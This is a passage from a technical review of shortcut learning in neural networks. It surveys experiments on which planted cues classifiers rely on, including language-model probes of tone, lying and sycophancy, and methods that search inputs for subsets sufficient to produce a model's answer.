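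They also merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and retrained the last two layers of a network on the merged labels. The units for each group responded about equally to all five of its classes. When they trained on the original ten labels, the units specialized. They separately trained whole networks on digits and on photographs. The networks trained with ten labels were more accurate under adversarial changes than those trained with two, even though the researchers scored both only on the two-way distinction.

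Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent with the finer labels learns one feature per unit on their cluster data. A network that mixes features can also classify every cluster correctly and remain fragile, but gradient descent doesn't find it, so the result depends on the training method as well as the labels.

The choice of hidden unit also matters. Min and Vidal multiply a ReLU's response by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. A unit that averages 50 centres has a cosine of only 0.14 with each, so multiplying by the squared cosine cuts its response to a fiftieth, while a unit that points at a single centre keeps its full response to that centre. They conjecture that training with these units finds the separate features, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments.

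*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) finds a similar outcome with ordinary ReLU units and squared error. Each cluster in its data has its own centre and predictive direction. Almost every unit that starts from very small random weights specializes in one cluster, because solutions that mix clusters are unstable. This result applies to an early phase of training, before the units begin to affect one another.

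### Whether the theories conflict

Puli and colleagues predict that a classifier will rely heavily on one cue, while Frei and colleagues predict that it will rely on many. Both predictions follow from a preference for small weights, but the data differ. In Puli's data, the shortcut is present in every example at ten times the strength of the stable feature. In Frei's data, all the features are equally strong and each occurs in only a small share of the examples, so no single feature is enough to classify them all.

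A calculation for a linear classifier connects the two cases. The data are the same 100 clusters with one added cue that they all share, equal to +1 throughout the positive class and −1 throughout the negative class. The shared cue is no stronger than any cluster's own feature, but a single weight on it raises the margin in all 100 clusters, so the maximum-margin solution draws 99% of every score from the shared cue and 1% from the cluster's own feature. If the cue has the wrong sign in a new example, the classifier gets that example wrong.

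The shared cue does improve robustness by the usual measure, though. The shortest shift that changes an answer is now about 1.0, ten times as long as before. Among linear classifiers, the maximum-margin solution keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary. Frei and colleagues call their networks fragile by comparison with a nonlinear network. A classifier can therefore give the same answer after every small change to its input and still fail when a single cue reverses, so testing for one weakness reveals little about the other.

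The averaging result differs from Allen-Zhu and Li's, in which a network learns only one of a class's features, because the data are different. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, most examples show both features, so the network needs only one to classify them. In the cluster data, each example shows only its own cluster's feature, so it keeps influencing training until the network has learned that feature.

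The theories differ more seriously about what each hidden unit learns. In *Feature Averaging*, each unit mixes all the features of its class, while in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* each unit specializes in one cluster. The two proofs assume different losses and different relations between clusters and labels. Neither covers deep networks trained on photographs or text, so they don't show which pattern to expect in those networks.

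## Experiments with planted features

Four rules fit the trimmed collection of drawings, where right angles and equal sides always occur together, and a simple detector's starting weights determine which one it learns. Larger networks are more predictable. To measure which cues they tend to rely on, researchers build training data in which they know every cue that predicts the label. They train a network on these data, then test it on disagreement cases, which they make by changing one cue and keeping the others the same.

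### One simple cue against many complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as the feature allows. On a "linear" coordinate, one class has values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. On a "5-slab" coordinate, the two classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

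One of their datasets has 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab kind. Each coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly. After training, the researchers replaced some coordinates in each test example with the same coordinates from another example chosen at random. This breaks the link between the replaced coordinates and the label.

Replacing the linear coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Replacing all 49 complex coordinates did not change their answers and barely changed the scores behind them. The 49 replacements came from a single example, so about half the time they all pointed to the other class. Even then, the networks gave their original answers with nearly the same confidence. In this report's terms, the linear coordinate was sufficient for the networks.

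The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. It also held for a dataset with one 5-slab coordinate and 49 7-slab coordinates, where the 5-slab coordinate was the simplest feature, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units trained on one simple coordinate and 249 complex ones. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate and trained on the same number of examples, networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex coordinates, so those coordinates weren't too hard to learn.

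Another version of the test used images. Images in one class joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, and images in the other joined a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks, trained on 50,000 such images, relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the photographs left their scores essentially unchanged, even though one of the four, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

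An attack on the networks supports the same conclusion. The researchers searched for a single small change that would ruin a network's accuracy when added to every input. For the dataset with one linear coordinate, 99.6% of the change fell on that coordinate, and for the joined images, 99.3% fell on the digit.

In these experiments the simple cue was perfectly reliable, so the networks lost nothing on ordinary test data by using it alone. Shah and colleagues then made the cue unreliable by giving the linear coordinate a random, uninformative value between −0.1 and 0.1 in a tenth of the examples. A network using only this coordinate could therefore reach at most 95% accuracy. The other coordinates were 7-slabs, and each still predicted the label perfectly. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and about 50% when the linear coordinate was randomized. An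 extensive search over training settings didn't improve on this. Without the linear coordinate, the same kinds of network reached 100%.

The classifiers' accuracy on the training examples was at least 98.4%, so they had fitted most of the examples that the linear coordinate gets wrong. They must have fitted these largely by memorization, because what they learned didn't carry over to new examples. This matches the second stage of Allen-Zhu and Li's model.

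The artificial data puts slab features at a large disadvantage. With an odd number of evenly spaced bands, both classes have the same average position on a slab coordinate. Several theories predict that a network first learns from differences between class averages, in which case it would get no early signal from a slab. Most features in photographs or text aren't this hard to detect. The joined images are a fairer test, although digits are still far easier to classify than photographs.

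Each of these features is also enough on its own to determine the class, so the experiments test redundant features rather than features that are required together. The results are still relevant to joint requirements. If the class had required both the digit and the photograph, the training images would have been the same, and these networks would have accepted any image with the right digit.

### Predictivity and availability

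Networks also prefer some cues for reasons other than complexity. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images with planted colours, shapes and textures. When two features were equally predictive, the trained network mainly represented one of them, usually the one that a linear classifier could most easily read from the untrained network's internal signals. In some cases, a network relied on a feature with a linear relation to the label instead of a more predictive one with a nonlinear relation.

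Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, followed this up by varying two properties separately. A cue's predictivity is how often it indicates the correct label in training. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Their artificial data contain a shortcut cue $z_s$ and a core cue $z_c$. Both vary around a positive average in one class and a negative average in the other, and the distance between the averages sets the predictivity. The input is a list of 100 numbers,

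$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each cue appears in the input without changing how well it predicts the label.

The core cue always had a predictivity of 90%. In one series of experiments, the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and a signal 64 times as strong as the core cue's. Adding the shortcut raises the best possible accuracy only from 90% to 90.7%. The best possible classifier still gives the shortcut some weight, about two fifths of what it gives the core cue. The researchers therefore measured "shortcut bias", which is how much more a network's answers follow the shortcut than the best classifier's answers do. They tested each network on 900 combinations of the two cues, including many in which the cues disagreed.

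When two cues were equally predictive, networks with eight hidden layers preferred the more available one. If that cue's signal was strong enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias increased with depth and was larger in networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) than in linear networks of the same shape. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias, while linear models showed little of it.

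That seems to contradict the linear detector of squares, in which a signal three times as strong supplied nine tenths of the margin. The results differ because each cue in the data used by Hermann and colleagues is wrong for at least a tenth of the examples, so the classes overlap and no weights classify everything correctly. Their training loss, squared error, determines how much each cue should contribute to the score. If a cue's signal becomes 64 times as strong, its best weight shrinks by the same factor, so its contribution stays the same.

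The trimmed drawings don't determine how much each cue contributes in this way, and the maximum-margin solution relies mostly on the stronger signal. Scale therefore has little effect on a linear model when the errors left by one cue force it to use the other, provided that training lasts long enough for the weaker signal to catch up. When either cue would be enough on its own, scale determines which one the model mostly uses.

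The same paper proves that linear networks are "unbiased", but this result needs a similar qualification. The theory covers very wide networks with one hidden layer, in the limit where examples of a class hardly vary. In that limit the classes barely overlap, and the linear solution again weights each cue by its scale, as the detector of squares does. The paper measures bias by how much rescaling a cue changes the shape of the learned function. A linear network in this limit can learn only one shape, so the measure is zero for both cues, however unequal their contributions.

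For ReLU networks, the measure does distinguish between the cues. Let the cues have scales $a_1$ and $a_2$, and let their averages in the two classes be $\pm\mu_1$ and $\pm\mu_2$. The bias is towards the more available cue whenever

$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2) > 0$$

This always holds if the cues are equally predictive and differ in scale. For predictivities of 85% and 90%, it holds once the shortcut's signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the core cue's. The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size in a trained network, because it relies on an approximation to the network's behaviour and the difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure.

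One likely reason a hidden layer matters is that a linear model can correct the shortcut's errors only by using the core cue, whereas a nonlinear network can also fit some of the training examples the shortcut gets wrong by responding nonlinearly to the shortcut, without learning much about the faint core cue.

Hermann and colleagues then drew the two cues as a circle and a square, placed at random in an image, and used the colour of each shape to show its cue's value. A larger shape is more available because it covers more pixels. When the shortcut shape had four times the area of the other shape, a ResNet-18 relied on it too much even when its colour was less predictive.

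The researchers found the same pattern in Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. The bird predicted the label in 99% of training images, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with mismatched backgrounds fell sharply, far more than it would have for a classifier that made the best statistical use of both cues. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the networks rely more on the bird. The background changes also affected a network pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer trained on the new task.

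In these experiments, the researchers changed availability directly and the networks' reliance followed, so availability is more than another name for whatever a network uses. However, they defined availability in advance as signal strength in the artificial data, while for the photographs they had to guess which property matters. Enlarging a bird shows more of its shape and plumage and covers more of the background, so it doesn't change availability alone.

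### When the complex cue keeps some influence

The networks trained on joined images ignored the photographs when the digit alone was enough to classify every training example. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) tested a case where the digit only narrowed down the answer. Each training image combined a digit with a photograph of a car, cat, dog or truck, and the label depended only on the photograph. The digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, and the digit 2 only with dogs and trucks. The test images contained every combination.

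| Photograph | Usual answer with digit 1 | Usual answer with digit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | car (seen in training) | truck |
| Cat | cat (seen in training) | dog |
| Dog | cat | dog (seen in training) |
| Truck | car | truck (seen in training) |

When a test image contained the digit 1, a ResNet-18 gave one of the two answers associated with that digit 99.7% of the time. When the photograph showed a dog, the network answered "cat" 99% of the time. Its overall accuracy was only 49%, but it distinguished animals from vehicles 97% of the time. It used the digit to exclude two of the four classes and the photograph to choose between the remaining two.

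The network learned a second feature well here, which the theory of fading pull explains. The digit alone leaves a 50% chance of error on every training image, so every example keeps pulling until the network learns to use the photograph. In the noisy data of Shah and colleagues, by contrast, the simple cue left only a tenth of the examples unresolved, and the networks could memorize most of the ones it got wrong.

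The network treated the digit as necessary, even though the photograph alone would have been enough to classify every training image. It no longer classified a photograph of a dog as a dog when the 2 was missing. Treating a cue as necessary is a different fault from treating it as sufficient, and it produces misses as well as false positives.

Du found similar results with other pairings. In one test, Du reversed the roles, so that the digit determined the label and each kind of photograph went with only some of the digits. The network used the digit and was right 99.2% of the time. When each image combined a digit, a photograph and a white patch in one of two positions, the network used the patch first, then the digit and finally the photograph. Du also inverted the colours of the digits 0 to 4 and left 5 to 9 unchanged. The network sorted these digits by background colour first and by shape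 second, so it usually misread a 4 with the wrong background as a 9.

The network did lose some of the information about the photographs. Retraining only its last layer, on images in which the digit no longer predicted the photograph, raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, but a network trained on the photographs alone reached 88%. Du doesn't present the results as contradicting earlier work, and says that such strict hierarchies may be hard to observe outside artificial data. In a less tidy experiment, with four kinds of image corruption each applied to two classes of photograph, the ordering was much harder to see.

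These results limit the claim about extreme simplicity bias but don't overturn it. A network can learn a complex feature alongside a simple one if the simple one doesn't determine the label for enough of the training examples. The results are less reassuring about the trimmed squares, where the right angle determines the label for every training example.

### Changing which cue wins

If gradient descent alone caused the preference for simple cues, changing the network's units should make little difference. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, the curve that determines each unit's response to its input. Most networks use a ReLU or something similar. The researchers instead let a program choose a curve made of about 50 straight segments. It repeatedly trained a network from new random weights with the current curve,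 measured the network's error on separate validation images, and adjusted the curve to reduce it.

One experiment used collages that joined digits and photographs from ten classes, and both parts predicted the label in training. A network with ReLUs relied only on the digits, so its accuracy was at chance, 10%, when only the photograph was informative. With the same training images and network size, an activation function chosen to favour the photographs made a network rely on them much more, while one chosen to favour the digits shifted its reliance towards the digits.

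This result shows that the winning cue depends on the match between the network and the data, and that gradient descent doesn't determine it. The comparison of optimizers by Vasudeva and colleagues supports this. The result from Teney and colleagues doesn't show how to find the right curve without disagreement cases. They chose the curve that favoured photographs by using validation images with random digits, which gave the program information that the training images lacked.

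Even then, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on data where only the photographs were predictive. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits, so the result depended on stopping early. The return to the digits also shows that a network doesn't always keep relying on the cue it uses early in training, although the simplest account of gradient starvation would suggest that it does.

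The same search brought little improvement on ordinary image classification. Starting from a ReLU, it produced a curve very close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. More irregular curves did clearly improve accuracy in predicting numerical values and classifying tables of data, because they helped networks learn more complex functions. A bias towards simple functions therefore suits ordinary photographs, even though it leads networks to the wrong cue in collages, and removing it altogether would probably do more harm than good. Teney and colleagues mostly used small fully connected networks, so the size of the effect in modern image networks is uncertain.

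### Text features in language models

An informal experiment published online in 2026 ran the same kind of contest on text. In one contest, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B learned to distinguish Spanish passages containing computer code from English prose, so either the language or the presence of code was enough to tell them apart. When tested on Spanish prose and English passages containing code, the model classified them by language.

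The experiment covered 37 features with two values each, including tone, grammar, subject matter, planted words, lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). The features formed 663 usable pairs, and each pair could agree in two ways, which made 1,326 contests. One language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote most of the passages, and another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked that they had the intended features.

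The experiment compared two main kinds of classifier, fine-tuned language models and probes. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights of the language model so that it outputs the right class. A probe is a linear classifier trained on the language model's internal signals, averaged over the passage, while the model itself stays unchanged.

Giving each feature a single "strength" predicted most of the outcomes. As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one the classifier will follow and how confidently. To test this, the experimenter left out each pair of features in turn, estimated the strengths from the remaining pairs, and used them to predict the result for the omitted pair.

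| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly in held-out pairs | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Share of the variation in winning margin explained | 74% | 85% |
| Triplets in which A beats B, B beats C and A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace some of the letters. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training data paired lying with emotional language and accuracy with a neutral tone. When tested on a calm passage about tides in which every sentence was absurdly false, the model put it in the neutral, accurate class with a probability of about 99.6%.

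A short calculation explains why strengths work so well for probes. Let the vector $\delta_A$ be the change that feature A makes to the averaged internal signals, and $\delta_B$ the change that feature B makes. If A and B always agree in training, a simple probe points in the direction $\delta_A + \delta_B$. For a passage with A but not B, its score, measured from the midpoint between the classes, is

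$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_A - \delta_B)\cdot(\delta_A + \delta_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\delta_A\rVert^2 - \lVert\delta_B\rVert^2\right)$$

The feature with the larger effect on the signals determines the outcome, regardless of how the two directions overlap. The same arithmetic applies to the detector of squares, where signals of 3 and 1 give an oblong a score proportional to 9 − 1. The formula assumes that the effects of the features add up, which is only approximately true of a language model.

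Fine-tuning changes the internal signals, so this calculation doesn't apply directly to it. The strength rankings for fine-tuning and probes had a correlation of only 0.63. For example, a planted word or string could be much stronger in fine-tuning than its effect on the averaged signals suggested. Rankings were similar across language models, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

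Naming the intended feature in the instructions helped fine-tuned models. For example, when the prompt asked the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained, its answers usually followed that feature more closely. This also happened in most cases where the named feature had previously influenced the answers less than a competing one, although some features that were already very strong became less influential when named. Naming hardly affected the probes, even when the instruction came before the passage, so it changed the model's answers without much changing how the model represented the passage. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, naming also worked for difficult features such as lying.

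Making the losing feature more obvious was less effective. Intensifying it, for example by making every sentence of a passage a blatant lie, moved fine-tuned models towards that feature by an average of 3.7 in log-odds. This reversed 58% of the nearly tied contests but few of the decisive ones. It reversed one of the 663 probe contests.

Another test added training examples of one kind in which the two features disagreed, labelled according to the weaker feature. If equal sides alone defined the class "square", this would be like adding oblongs labelled "not a square" and then testing the detector on rhombuses. For nearly every pair of features, the classifier shifted towards the intended one, and for 69% of pairs it classified the unseen combination correctly. Most failures occurred where the gap in strength between the features was largest, and most involved lying and similar behaviours.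 In a separate test that added a few disagreement cases of both kinds, the effect depended on the number of these cases rather than their share of the training set.

Assigning each feature a fixed strength does not fully predict which one a model learns. For some pairs of features, the result depended on how their values were paired in training. For example, a fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hesitant ones were sad, but learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs learned neither and gave the same answer to almost every passage.

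An AI system carried out most of the work, and the human checks consisted mainly of reading its reports and looking at samples of the data and results. The experimenter thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but put the chance that the overall picture was right at about 80%. The main concern was that the writing model may have expressed lying less consistently than it expressed Spanish in the generated passages, which would make lying look weak for reasons unrelated to training. The tests with blatant lies make this less likely to be the full explanation, but they came from the same process.

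The tests also compared only two features at a time. With six correlated features, probes and fine-tuned models agreed less. Ordinary training data contain far more than six cues that tend to agree, so a ranking built from pairs may not predict which of them a classifier will use.

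## Tests of what is enough for a trained model

Researchers who plant cues in a training set know which ones to test, but nobody has a list of cues for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs or text. Several methods therefore start from the trained classifier and search each input for a small part that is enough to produce its answer.

### Searching for a sufficient subset

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the model's confidence in its answer above a chosen threshold when neutral values replace all the other features. For an image, the features are pixels, and the neutral value is usually the average over the dataset. Their algorithm works as follows:

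1. Try masking each remaining pixel, and permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the model's confidence least.
2. Repeat until every pixel is masked, and record the order.
3. Restore the pixels in reverse order until confidence reaches the threshold. The restored pixels are a sufficient subset.
4. Mask that subset in the original image and search the other pixels for another one. Stop when those pixels no longer reach the threshold together.

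The search continues after confidence first falls below the threshold, because confidence can recover as more pixels are masked. The search can miss the smallest subset, but masking any one pixel in the subset it returns lowers confidence below the threshold.

The number of subsets can indicate how the model combines features. Carter and colleagues show that the algorithm returns a separate subset for each pattern if any one of them is enough for the model, and a single subset containing all of them if the model requires every one. For a square, the algorithm should therefore return two subsets if the detector requires either a right angle or equal sides, and one subset if it requires both.

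The threshold can change this result. In the trimmed collection, 51% of the figures have a right angle, so masking that feature sets it to 0.51 rather than zero. The "A and B" detector, with weights of 8 and 8 and a constant of −10, then gives a square with a masked right angle an 89% probability. At a threshold of 99%, the algorithm correctly returns the two features together. At 85%, it returns each feature as sufficient alone, although the detector gives a real oblong only a 12% probability.

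### Confident answers from a few pixels

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) applied the search to three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The subsets that produced 99% confidence averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or about 25 of its 1,024 pixels, and looked meaningless to people. The researchers use the term overinterpretation for cases where a model treats parts of an image that contain no meaningful feature as strong evidence for a class.

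They also kept the 5% of pixels that the search ranked highest in each test image and masked the rest. The networks' accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of that on full images, and their average confidence rose slightly. With a random 5% of the pixels, the networks did no better than guessing. The search partly guarantees the high accuracy, because it chooses pixels that preserve the network's own answer, right or wrong, but it is surprising that so few pixels can preserve it.

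Four people tried to classify 100 of these images. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. People classify about 94% of the complete images correctly.

The original search would have needed about four billion runs of the network per ImageNet image, so the researchers used a faster version that ranks pixels by the gradient and masks 100 at a time. On average, 9% of an image was enough to give Inception v3, a standard image network, 90% confidence. In a picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table. In a picture of a giant panda they included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light they consisted of sky. Across 1,000 images, the sufficient pixels were concentrated along the borders, whereas the object is usually near the centre.

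This doesn't prove that the network ignores the centre. The faster search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the original search produced a different pattern. As Carter and colleagues say, every subset is enough for the model, whichever search found it. But an image can contain many such subsets, so finding one at the border doesn't show that border pixels determine the answer when the whole image is visible.

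The subsets also depend on the particular network. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, got only 25.8% of them right. This is another sign of underspecification, since the two networks do equally well on complete images.

General overconfidence explains only part of the result. After the researchers recalibrated one ResNet18 so that its confidence better matched its accuracy, its average subset grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. The network was less confident about the images it misclassified, yet those images had smaller subsets than the ones it classified correctly. A network trained to resist adversarial changes and a vision transformer (an image network based on attention) also showed overinterpretation.

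Two changes made the subsets larger. The first was averaging several networks, which in theory helps when they have learned different cues. An ensemble of five ResNet18s scored 96.1%, against 95.2% for one network. Carter and colleagues suggest that an ensemble reaches high confidence only when several independently trained feature detectors respond together. The second change was input dropout, which sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero during training and testing. It lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 1.0 to 2.6 points but raised it on corrupted images by 5 to 6 points. A larger subset is only indirect evidence of a better rule, because the extra pixels may only add evidence of the same kind, not a second condition.

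### Single words and small patches

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, ran a similar search on text. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the model's answer stays the same. A word's importance is how much the probability of that answer drops when the word is removed, which they estimated from the gradient. At each step, they also tried several of the least important words as candidates for removal, to find the shortest possible input.

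They tested models on answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), judging whether a second sentence follows from a first (SNLI), and answering questions about a picture (VQA). They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

| Task | Average words left | Human score, original input | Human score, reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
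| SNLI, entailment examples | 1.5 (all SNLI examples) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The models gave the same answers for both versions, usually with little loss of confidence. In one SQuAD example, cutting the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did" left the model's correct answer unchanged and raised its confidence from 78% to 91%. The paragraph remained intact, so the model could still pick a likely answer from it. The example is evidence that the rest of the question had little influence, but weaker evidence that "did" determined the answer.

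In another example, closer to the problem of joint conditions, the paragraph gave the practice grounds of two American football teams, and the question was where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl. The search removed "Broncos" first. Without it nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence stayed around 90%. Feng and colleagues attribute this to training, which never required the model to be less confident when a question was unanswerable.

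As a remedy they trained the models further, on

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary examples. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards spreading probability over the possible answers (high entropy, $H$) on reduced examples $\tilde{x}$. Accuracy hardly changed. The average reduced question in SQuAD grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, but the average reduced sentence in SNLI grew only from 1.5 to 2.2.

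Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a classifier that calculates the evidence for each class from each small patch of an image separately, then averages it over all the patches, ignoring where they are. In images 224 pixels wide, the correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes 87.6% of the time with patches 33 pixels wide, and 80.5% with patches 17 pixels wide. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%.

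A BagNet cannot require two distant parts to occur together. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle, since it ignores whether there is also a frame and a saddle. The BagNet often recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people had held their catch for the photographs.

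The BagNet's accuracy proves that small patches are enough for most of ImageNet, but an ordinary network might still combine them differently. To check, the researchers masked several separate parts of an image, one at a time and then together. If $\ell$ is the score for a class and $\delta_i$ is the change made by masking part $i$, a model that simply adds up evidence from separate parts satisfies

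$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

VGG-16, an older network, came close to this for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks matched it less closely, and masking small patches affected them less. So the bag of patches describes VGG-16 well, but is less accurate for later networks. Even in later networks, an interaction between distant parts doesn't prove that the network requires both.

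### Whether masked inputs are a fair test

A photograph with 95% of its pixels masked is unlike anything in the training data, so a network's response to it may reveal little about how the network handles ordinary photographs. Carter and colleagues answered this objection by training new networks only on the remaining pixel subsets, so masked test images were no longer unusual for them.

| Network | Trained and tested on full images | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
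|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The researchers conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns that carry over to held-out images. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy with a selected tenth of the pixels, compared with 77.2% for a network trained and tested on full images. But a random tenth gave 64.5%, and random pixels did slightly better than selected ones on the easier measure of whether the correct class was among the top five predictions. A random tenth still gives a coarse view of the whole picture, so much of the ImageNet result doesn't depend on which pixels the search chose.

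Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identify a more serious difficulty with retraining. Suppose that the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and that someone masks the object. A new network can read the answer from the position of the mask. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image. The information that $x'$ gives about the class, written $I(x'; C)$, is then

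$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the information that the visible pixel values add once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third offsets the second, but is zero if the masked image reveals the mask, for example because all the removed pixels have a reserved value.

Carter and colleagues replaced removed pixels with zero, so the new networks could probably distinguish the positions that the search had chosen to support the first network's answer. In their supplement, a ResNet20 trained and tested on a ResNet18's subsets scored 94.9%, while ResNet20s trained on complete images scored 92.5%. Selecting a twentieth of the pixels cannot add information about the object. The simplest explanation is that the selection passed on some of the more accurate ResNet18's answers,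 through the pixels' positions, their colours or both. This weakens the claim about patterns in the data, but not the finding that the original networks, trained on complete images, classified the subsets with high confidence.

*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) reports the same kind of leakage in artificial tasks built from AND, OR and XOR, where retrained models were more accurate than the unmasked inputs should have allowed. Rong and colleagues propose replacing the missing pixels with noisy estimates that make the mask hard to detect, and then skipping the retraining. Another remedy, described in *Don't be fooled* (2023), is to train one model on randomly masked inputs and use it for every comparison, so that it cannot adapt to a particular way of choosing features. *Hide&Seek* (2026) fills the gaps with values drawn from each feature's own distribution and reports no leakage in its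 tests. It also tries a method with a stronger guarantee, but that guarantee assumes a fixed set of masked features, and the paper's network selects the set separately for each input.

### Keeping the cue and changing its context

A common alternative to masking the context is to remove the cue and see whether the answer changes. Joshi and colleagues point out that this tests only whether the cue is necessary. For example, removing the right angles from a square while keeping the sides equal produces a rhombus. A detector that checks only for right angles (rule "A") rejects the rhombus, but so does one that correctly checks for equal sides as well ("A and B"), so the test doesn't distinguish them. Making the sides unequal while keeping the right angles does, because only the faulty detector accepts the resulting oblong.

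As with Kelly and Chockler's ladybug, masking the sides wouldn't be a full substitute, because it removes evidence for a square without adding evidence against one.

The best-known language test that keeps the cue is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019. The task is to decide whether a first sentence entails a second, and the cue is word overlap. Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, whether or not the entailment holds. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", but a model that treats overlap as sufficient will classify this pair as entailment.

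Joshi and colleagues trained two language models on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. They tested the models on HANS and on held-out MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the words in the second sentence appear in the first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
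| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large wrongly found an entailment in 44% of the HANS pairs without one, but in only 6% of the MNLI pairs. Joshi and colleagues explain that a test writer who changes the right answer but keeps the word overlap has to change something else. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive or an opening "probably". A model may therefore fail because it handles those constructions badly, not only because it relies on overlap.

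The mistakes were mostly in one direction, though. Both models were almost perfect on the HANS pairs where entailment holds, so when they failed on an unfamiliar construction, they had nearly always predicted entailment because of the overlap. Overlap seems to be a default that familiar evidence can override. How often that happens depends on the contexts in the test, just as the probability of sufficiency (PS) of a match depends on how often oxygen is present. Neither 44% nor 6% can be called the model's true error rate without specifying which sentences it will be given.

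### Balancing the data and deleting the feature

The same researchers asked whether removing the correlation between a cue and the label would make a model indifferent to the cue. They compared word overlap, which is often necessary for entailment, with an irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks added to the end of the second sentence. For each cue they divided the MNLI pairs into two groups and balanced the labels within each. They trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other.

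Accuracy was similar in both groups for the exclamation marks, but not for overlap. A model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially where the answer was entailment, although overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. The two groups require different knowledge. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" requires only a synonym, while inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada is staying in a cold place requires a fact about Canada. Balancing normally keeps both groups in the training set, so this test was harsher than the usual remedy, but it shows that a model can fail to learn the other conditions even when a necessary cue no longer predicts the label.

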